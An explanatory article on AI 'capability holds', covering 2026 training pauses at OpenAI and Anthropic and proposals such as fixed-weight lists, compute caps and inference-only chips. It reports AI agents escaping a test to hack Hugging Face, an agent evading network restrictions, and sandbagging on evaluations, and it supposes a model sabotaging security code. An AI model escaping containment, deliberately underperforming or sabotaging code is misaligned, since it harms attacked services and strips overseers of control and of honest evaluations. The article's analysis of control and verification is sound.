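# What exactly is frozen in a frontier capability hold

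## What a capability hold is for, and what could be frozen

A capability hold is a period in which AI developers deliberately keep the most advanced AI from becoming more capable. Unlike in a shutdown, existing models stay in use, ideally for research into how to make stronger ones safe. Supporters disagree about what to freeze. Some would fix a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that, together with its architecture, determine how it responds. Others would cap the computing power used in training, or the scores that models may reach on tests. The choice matters because a developer can follow some of these rules exactly and still end up with much more capable AI.

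The nearest practical examples are partial pauses in 2026 at two American developers, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude). The pauses varied in what they stopped.

### The company holds of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then resumed the work in stages under tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning,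 a model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune noted that other research and work on customer products did too. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra* (2026).

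OpenAI paused one kind of training long enough to rebuild the environment it ran in, but the pause did not freeze capability level. In the same September post, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was the first it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, well ahead of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it would release Astra soon.

A second and much broader pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to search without internet access got around its network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. (Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights.) The pause was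 to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defenses to find holes. Teams of agents that it assigned to the red-teaming found several ways out. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Internet access remained barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a later statement on limits to superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

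Anthropic's summer pause also concerned reinforcement learning. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks) for several weeks and had halted external cyber evaluations.

Its November measure applied much earlier in a model's development. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment (getting the model to behave as its makers intend), according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No incident prompted the decision. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it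 if safety progress did not satisfy the company by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Smaller-scale research continued, as Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) also reports. Amodei conceded in his notes that this research would recover some but by no means all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

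It is hard to say how much a six-week delay holds back. Amodei called it substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A week of delay in late 2026 therefore probably held back more capability than a week in 2025. A critic raised a more basic problem in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. The length of the delay therefore rests on Anthropic's word. The delay itself does look real. The same critic grants that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false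 statement carries legal risk, and concludes that the company did move something.

### What a hold is meant to gain

The 2026 pauses served mainly to repair safeguards. A capability hold in the full sense has the larger aim of using research done by AI to make the next systems safer. The reasoning is that the damage an AI system can do depends heavily on how capable it is, and AI may be able to do useful research before it is capable enough for a misbehaving copy to cause a catastrophe. If developers stop at that point, they can still get more research by running more copies and running them for longer, without making each copy more capable.

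Amodei (2026) makes part of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he argues for slowing down rather than stopping. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to much effect, and so taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, adds a reason to hold later rather than earlier, which is that extra time is worth more when the available AI is smarter and can do more of the safety work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it therefore criticizes some slowdown rules for providing most of their extra time at fairly low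 capability.

There may be no comfortable capability level at which to stop, because the abilities that make a model a good safety researcher (writing code, finding flaws in software, working for days without help) are close to those that make it dangerous when it goes wrong. A level that is safe for one copy also may not be safe for many. A swarm carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. Running more copies produces more research but also allows larger attacks, so a hold that relies on many copies needs monitoring and containment that scale with their number.

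*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, worried that AI would soon automate AI research and push capability ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control it, while competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and that some in the industry saw the summer's pauses as its direct result. The incidents themselves seem enough to explain OpenAI's pause. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not say what a slowdown should fix. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe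 Superintelligence, signed but commented that a bad implementation could make things worse.

A week later, the AI Futures Project defined pacing as controlling how soon developers in one country, or in the whole world, build AIs that exceed a specified level of capability. A capability hold is the strictest form of pacing, in which developers build no such AIs for a set period. Many who favor pacing would not go that far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because Amodei believes developers can build it safely. But any version of pacing needs a way to tell whether an AI exceeds the specified level, and a hold needs it most, since exceeding that level even slightly would break it.

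### From training data to finished work

An AI system passes through several stages before it produces any research, and a hold can act on each of them.

Developers first pretrain the model by feeding it a very large body of text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. They measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six FLOP per weight per token, so a hypothetical model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute adjusts this count for improvements in algorithms since a reference date. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, each FLOP counts double. Developers can also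 measure the result of pretraining with log-perplexity, which scores how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI has proposed thresholds based partly on this measure.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, writes software and carries out instructions. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, and it changes the weights again. OpenAI's August pause applied to this stage.

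After training ends, a model's weights stay fixed during inference, but its capability still depends on how it is run. The same model usually does better on hard problems when it can use more computation to think before it answers. It also does better inside a good scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and other copies of the model to work with. For example, a model that can run its own code and read the error messages will fix bugs that it would miss if it had to answer in one go.

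The last item is the number of copies. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about two FLOP per weight for each token it produces, so the compute that trained the made-up model could instead generate some 60 trillion tokens. That is enough for about 38,000 copies to work around the clock for a year at 50 tokens a second each. The true number would be lower, since reading documents also takes compute and chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. Even so, a hold need not leave computers idle, because a developer that gives up a training run can use the compute to run a great many copies.

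The proposals for a hold act at these points:

| What the hold fixes | Where it acts | What developers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | At the end of all training | Scaffold, thinking time, number of copies |
| Pretraining compute or prediction loss | Pretraining | Post-training and everything after it |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Scaffold, thinking time, copies; also pretraining, unless another rule covers it |
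| Benchmark scores | The results of a chosen set of tests | Anything that leaves the scores under the ceiling |
| Elicited capability | The best performance testers can get from a model with a stated budget of effort, tools and compute | Number of copies, and often their speed and cost |
| Research use or risk | What developers do with a model, or how dangerous their operation is | Capability itself, within those limits |

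Limits on weights, training compute and post-training restrict inputs. An inspector can in principle check them without measuring the model's capability, and a compute cap applies before a dangerous model exists. But the same input can yield more capability next year than it does now. Limits on prediction loss, benchmark scores and elicited capability restrict measured results. They can catch a gain whatever its cause, provided the test detects it, but only once there is a model to test. Companies may also game the measurement. The AI Futures Project warns that they could train models to underperform deliberately on tests of AI research skill, though it expects auditors to be able to detect this.

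Evaluators often report results as a time horizon, a measure METR developed. They record how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. A hold could set its ceiling at a particular time horizon, but it would also have to specify which tasks count and what scaffold the model gets.

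### Research labor and capability creep

The purpose of a hold implies two tests for any definition of it. The first is how much research labor it allows, meaning the total research work of all AI copies, given their number, speed and quality. The second is how much capability creep it allows, meaning how far AI abilities can rise while everyone obeys the letter of the rule. A rule that forbids all use of AI prevents creep but allows no research labor, while a rule that permits everything allows plenty of labor but does nothing to limit creep.

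The company pauses so far differ widely on these tests. For 11 days in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and let them use tools inside the company only on the terms the red-teaming required. That left little room for creep in those models, but it also meant they did little research. During Anthropic's delay, Claude kept working. Mathur reports that it was helping to write in-house replacements for outside software, which is the kind of safety-related work a hold should produce. But the delay by itself left Anthropic free to keep post-training its existing models and to build better scaffolds for them. Its smaller experiments also continued, and what it learns from them can make the January run more efficient than the November one would have been.

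Stricter rules can allow some capability progress too. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's plan is a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers. This would make frontier training impossible, and would also prevent safety research on the companies' own machines unless the rule set aside some compute for it. The group notes that human engineers would still make inference more efficient, and that companies might stockpile training data to use when the pause ends.

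## Fixed weights: no new models

The strictest kind of hold fixes the models themselves. A regulator, or the parties to a treaty, would draw up a list of approved models. Operators of large computing clusters could run those models freely, but they could not change the weights or run any other model, and developers would train no new frontier model until the hold ended. The rule would have to exempt models below a certain size, since nobody could stop a student from training a small model on one computer and there would be little point in trying. The list would also have to be closed, because if every new model that passed a safety test could join, capability would rise with each addition and the hold would become a licensing scheme. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist of CNAS, an American think tank, described a scheme of that kind, in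 which chips would deploy a model only after it scored above a threshold on a set evaluation.

### Writing the list and checking it

Each list entry would have to be a cryptographic hash rather than a product name, because companies often update the model behind a name. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a public algorithm computes from a file. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single weight flips about half of the bits, and finding a different file that matches would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which is infeasible. A company could therefore register its model without revealing it, by handing over the hash on the first day of the hold. An inspector could later recompute the hash from the file in the data center.

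A match shows that the approved file is on the disk, but the chips might be running something else. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) names two ways to check which model is running. The first is sampled recomputation. The operator logs inputs and outputs, and the inspector reruns a random sample on a trusted machine with the approved weights and compares the results. If an unapproved model produced 1% of the logged outputs, a sample of 500 would miss all of them with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a stated model produced a stated output, which an inspector can check without seeing the weights. Such proofs still require a great deal of computation for large models.

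The survey *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that inference is closer to deterministic than training, which helps inspectors. Still, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to accept small mismatches, and a cheat could try to hide a small change to the weights among them. Both methods also cover only declared work. An operator could keep an accurate log of some machines and train on others, so Lui adds that inspectors need some way to account for undeclared computation. They could, for instance, compare the number of logged tokens with what the chips could have produced.

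Chips might eventually do part of the checking. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that generates a random number and requires a licence for that number, signed with the regulator's private key. The matching public key is wired into the chip, so software cannot replace it. With a million chips, a thousand such circuits on each, and two licences a day for five years, the chance that an old licence would fit a new number is about 10⁻²⁵. A later design could tie each licence to the hash of an approved model, so the chip would not run any other file.

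### Copies, adapters and models that learn

Hashes are unforgiving, and several ordinary practices would break a match without producing what most people would call a new model.

Compression is the easiest to deal with. Developers often round each weight to fewer bits, say from 16 to 4, so the model takes up a quarter of the memory and costs less to run. This changes nearly the whole file, but the model behaves much as before, usually a little worse. If the rounding follows a published recipe, an inspector can apply it to the approved original and check that the result has the same hash as the compressed file. Some compression methods retrain the model to recover lost accuracy, and a strict rule would have to exclude those.

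Adapters cause the opposite problem, because they can change a model's behavior without changing the hash of its original weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a large table of weights *W* untouched and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 holds about 262,000, or 0.4% as many, and only those need training. A list that hashed only *W* would let anyone fine-tune an approved model freely, so the hash has to cover adapters too.

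In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The strict rule excludes the student because it has new weights, even though it is usually the weaker model. A student can also learn from answers that its teacher reached only after long thinking and checking with tools, and then give similar answers at once. Repeating this cycle may push capability up. An exception for small, cheaper models would allow more copies for research, but it would be hard to write one that still excluded this cycle.

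Models that learn during use are the hardest case. The rule permits a model that only keeps written notes, because its weights never change. It also permits any gains from better scaffolds and longer thinking. Other models adjust some of their weights as they work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as fine-tuning and adaptation grow more powerful, the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules. Inspectors can currently tell the two apart by the patterns of computation on the chips, but those patterns may converge.

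A fixed-weights rule is easier to check than a ban on "training", because an inspector can hash the weights before and after a job without deciding what kind of job it was. The rule still has to define "weight", because a developer could move learned numbers into a separate memory that the model reads from and claim that the weights hadn't changed. The safest definition would probably cover any stored numbers that an automatic optimization process has adjusted, and exempt readable text.

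### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how to build such a stop into hardware, which they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models fast but be useless in practice for training new ones. Holliday said chipmakers could also restrict them to approved models. As the new chips arrived, owners would phase out the old ones.

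This is possible because training requires more of a chip than inference does. During inference, data passes through the model in one direction and the chip only reads the weights. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and then updates it. By the usual rule of thumb, that triples the arithmetic per token. Training also needs extra memory for intermediate results, and fast links so that thousands of chips can share their updates. A designer can leave out or weaken several of these features with little harm to inference.

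The most extreme design has the weights built into the circuit. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, makes a chip called the HC1 that contains one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and cannot run any other. According to *Hardwired*, an article on the company, Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, though no one had published an independent test. Most of the gain comes from not moving weights between memory and processor. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this removes only part of the work of inference, because the chip must still store and move the data that builds up as a model reads a long text. Size is also a problem, because Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights and, at the same density, a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips working together.

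*Hardwired* reports that the HC1 has rewritable memory for LoRA adapters, so its model can still be changed even though the weights are etched into the chip. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade report on the same chip, states that nobody can correct, fine-tune or swap the model without making a new chip, but that holds only for the etched weights. An inference-only chip with rewritable adapter memory would need a check on the adapters as well.

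Existing inference chips do not reliably prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible, with one to four years of work remaining. Owners could probably convert some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort, so designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training and expect serious attempts to get around the limits. Chips with a single model etched in should be harder to use for training, and a pause would improve their economics. Few customers currently want hardware that can run only one model, because a better model appears within months.

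The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. Each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a column that Mint carried in English. ASML relies on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Fithian thinks China has come closest to building the whole chain at home but is still well short. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, also argues that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips.

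Existing chips are a harder problem. Governments would have to find and register most of them, which Fithian considers realistic because such expensive equipment leaves manufacturing, sales and tax records. They would also have to ensure that the registered chips were not used for training while the replacements were being built. Until better tools exist, people could do the checking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and the right to read messages, code and computing records.

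### Could it last ten years?

Holliday speaks of a pause of "maybe 10 years", and Eichengreen and his co-authors of a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume that the United States and China both want the pause, provided each can confirm that the other is keeping to it. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, but not for the full ten years.

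The estimate depends on how large the cheating would have to be to matter. Fithian puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. An evader would need at least that many chips and would have to convince the world for months that they were doing something else. A reader of the forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* objected that a pause that permits inference is harder to monitor than one that shuts everything down, because busy data centers would look normal. That seems right, but the models can't do any work during the hold unless inference is permitted.

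Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and that active concealment may raise that threshold. If each of Astra's chips counted as one H100, Astra would have ten times the 10,000 chips. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two thirds every year, that margin would be gone in about two years. For the margin to last ten years, the number needed could fall by only about 20% a year.

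The real margin is wider than that, because Astra's chips are probably much faster than H100s and an evader would want to beat Astra rather than match it. Efficiency gains should also slow down when nobody can run large experiments. Even so, a decade looks hard to reach by detection alone. The phase-out matters more, because it takes away the chips that an evader would use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes how, without a phase-out, compute keeps growing during a pause that everyone obeys, so a country that breaks out in secret can reach the frozen frontier faster each year. Under a hardwired pause, the stock of training-capable chips would shrink instead.

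Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that political patience could run out, that a poor census of chips could cause the plan to fail, and that the companies whose models are on the list could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

### All compute for outside customers

The hardwired pause would take years to set up, but the American government could impose the AI Futures Project's all-inference pause, the first of the group's four options, almost at once and without new chips or hashes. Companies would have to leave idle any compute they could not sell to outside customers, so nobody would have machine time left to change the weights. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the inference was real and the customers external, and protected whistleblowers would provide a second safeguard. The group regards this option as a stopgap until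 rules are in place that let training resume.

The group admits that efficiency gains would continue, allowing more copies to run on the same hardware, and that companies might stockpile training data. Stockpiling would be fairly easy, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. A friendly outside firm could buy the inference, collect and grade millions of attempts, and return them for training after the pause. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Stored attempts lose some value as training changes the model, because they show what the old model did, but they would still give the first run after the pause a head start.

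The bigger drawback for a capability hold is the loss of safety work inside the companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes customers, capability research and safety research as competing for the same chips, and with fixed weights, customers would get all of them. Outside safety groups could buy access to the models, but the people who know the models best could not use them. The AI Futures Project would like to set some compute aside for safety, but notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. Its later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), replaces the full stop with a cap on capability research of 15% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year.

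### When a flaw turns up

The main objection to fixed weights is that they would block much of the research the hold is meant to produce. Alignment depends largely on how developers train a model, and testing a new training method requires training a model with it. Researchers also deliberately train flaws into models, such as lying in certain situations, to test whether their methods can detect those flaws. Even checking a model's honesty can require changing its weights. The AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks to find out whether they have been hiding their skill, and a strict list would forbid that test.

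Suppose that two years into a hold, researchers discover that an approved model sabotages certain kinds of security code. They could not retrain the model to remove the behavior, but they could warn users, add instructions, put a filter around the model or take it off the approved list. Filters are often models too, and they need retraining as attackers find ways past them. Larsen and Dean treat these safeguard classifiers as a separate use of compute, at 4% of the total in their example. If the hold froze the classifiers' weights too, developers could not retrain them to block new attacks.

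A good deal of safety research could continue with fixed weights. Researchers could study a model's inner workings, attack it, test ways of monitoring it, and use the model itself to help with this work. They would also have years to study one model, whereas today a new one usually comes out before anyone has understood the last. But much of what they learned could not be applied until someone could train a model with it.

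A small retraining allowance would partly answer the objection. A contributor to an online forum, asking what society would lose if frontier training stopped, suggested letting each team use roughly 1% of a model's original training compute per year to update its weights. For a trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, enough to train it on another 200 billion tokens. Removing an unwanted behavior normally takes far less, so a team could run many experiments with the rest.

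That much compute would also allow other kinds of training. It would cover about 7.5 million attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning, if each attempt ran to 20,000 tokens and the model trained on all of them. That could make a model noticeably better at hacking or at AI research. The same compute could train a model with 100 billion weights from scratch on two trillion tokens, so the rule would have to limit the allowance to approved models. The rule would also have to specify whether the allowance is for each team or each model. If each team got a hundredth of a training run, a hundred teams would together have a full run every year. Developers can sometimes merge separately trained changes into one model, so an allowance for each model would be safer.

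Better algorithms would let a team do more training within the same compute limit. If the training achieved per FLOP tripled every year, an annual limit of one hundredth of the original compute would be worth 81% of the original run after four years, and the team could soon afterwards rebuild the whole model within that limit. At a 26% yearly gain, rebuilding it within the limit would become possible after 20 years. The limit should therefore shrink as training becomes more efficient, which requires someone to measure the efficiency gains.

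An allowance of this size, one hundredth of Astra's training run, would take a little over 400 chips working for a year on Fithian's figures, far fewer than Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000. Mint, by Eichengreen and his co-authors, proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Experimental models could stay inside the preserves and never go on the list, so researchers could try new alignment methods without releasing the models. Lui similarly warns against relying entirely on inference-only verification, because checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder but allows some training to continue.

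Repairs made in the preserve would be useful only once they were deployed outside it. They could be distributed as adapters, which would work even on a chip with the rest of the model etched in, and inspectors could add each adapter's hash to the list. The hash would identify the repair but not show whether it had also made the model more capable, so someone would have to test for that before approving it.

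## Limits on pretraining: compute or prediction loss

A hold could also let developers keep training models but limit how far pretraining goes. Safety researchers could then retrain a flawed model, or build a small one to test a new method, without getting its hash onto a list. The limit could apply to the computation used to train a model or to how well the model predicts text when pretraining ends. Either would restrict more than Anthropic's winter delay, which only postponed the start of one run.

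### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that would cap training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit its code, data and a compute estimate, and inspectors from both countries at the data center would have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely.

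As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The hypothetical trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 120 times as much. The cap is deliberately well below the frontier. Models that existed when the treaty took effect could stay in use, and for some time no new model trained from scratch could match the best of them.

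Developers could still improve the old models, so the draft sets a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Any further training of a pre-treaty model counts as post-training. For a trillion-weight model, the limit allows about 17 billion tokens per run, a twelfth of the 1% yearly retraining allowance that the forum contributor suggested. A strict hold would also have to apply the limit to the total across successive runs on the same model.

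The draft covers any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids most arguments about what counts as training. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on unmonitored machines would be very slow.

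They would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but they settle for compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer has to arrange for the chips in advance. Writers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind list similar advantages in a joint post: developers decide roughly how much compute to use before a training run begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies.

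It is also much easier to prevent a model from being trained than to control it later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, therefore wants the limit to apply to training, when inspectors can still look for large, conspicuous clusters.

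### The same cap buys more each year

*Taking control* (2023) proposed a moratorium on training above 10²⁴ FLOP two years before MIRI's draft. Other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and European Union law uses 10²⁵ to decide which models face extra duties. The 10²⁴ figure stayed the same between 2023 and 2025, but developers learned to train more capable models with that much compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 could produce a model that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, the same model would have required 3.6 × 10²⁷ in 2023.

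Both rates come from published estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023, put the yearly fall at about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It tracked how the least compute used to reach each of several capability levels fell over time. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold.

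Most other estimates fall in between. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale and found rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and says the evidence is poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and they sometimes tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

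MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. This is the right measure for a hold, because the best existing models stay in use and the cap stops working once a permitted run can match them. The table shows three rates, assuming a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a best existing model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute of a 10²⁴ run after one year | Cap that would hold capability still after one year | The same after three years | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches the best existing model |
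|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 years |

If the cap is set far below the frontier, new models would therefore overtake the old ones after one to four years unless the coalition had lowered the cap. Lowering it could be politically difficult. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. Because a fixed cap permits stronger models over time, either country could allow them simply by refusing to approve a lower cap.

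The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to shrink. At a threefold yearly gain, one H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. At a sixtyfold yearly gain, that would take eight months. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model.

Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap than it has so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more at larger scale. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If developers cannot scale up, much of this kind of progress should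 stop.

Epoch AI takes the finding seriously but notes that the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the paper had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains a large part of the gains, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A compute cap does not restrict data quality, and during a hold the existing frontier models could write, filter and grade data for smaller models.

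### Why MIRI would also ban research

A cap could also slow efficiency gains by limiting the experiments that produce them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates this effect by calculating the compute used in the original paper for each of 36 pretraining innovations in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting researchers to either the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

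MIRI's cap is much looser than the ones in this exercise. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, 1/250 of the treaty's threshold for monitoring a single run. A comparable discovery could happen during the hold without anyone needing permission for the training.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea still helps in a large model, so the real research used more compute. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, so they might need less than past research used. Among innovations that need substantial compute, the amount used has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a cap could slow progress more in future than it would have in the past. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that innovations that work without much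 compute can bring gains of up to 3.5-fold, but that the most valuable ones depend on scale.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap must be combined with a research ban. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, holding capability constant for ten years would mean lowering the cap to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half the compute used in the transformer paper. Their draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over scattered machines, and work on better AI chips. Medical, scientific and other specialized uses would stay legal. For runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods as a sign of banned research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues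 think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

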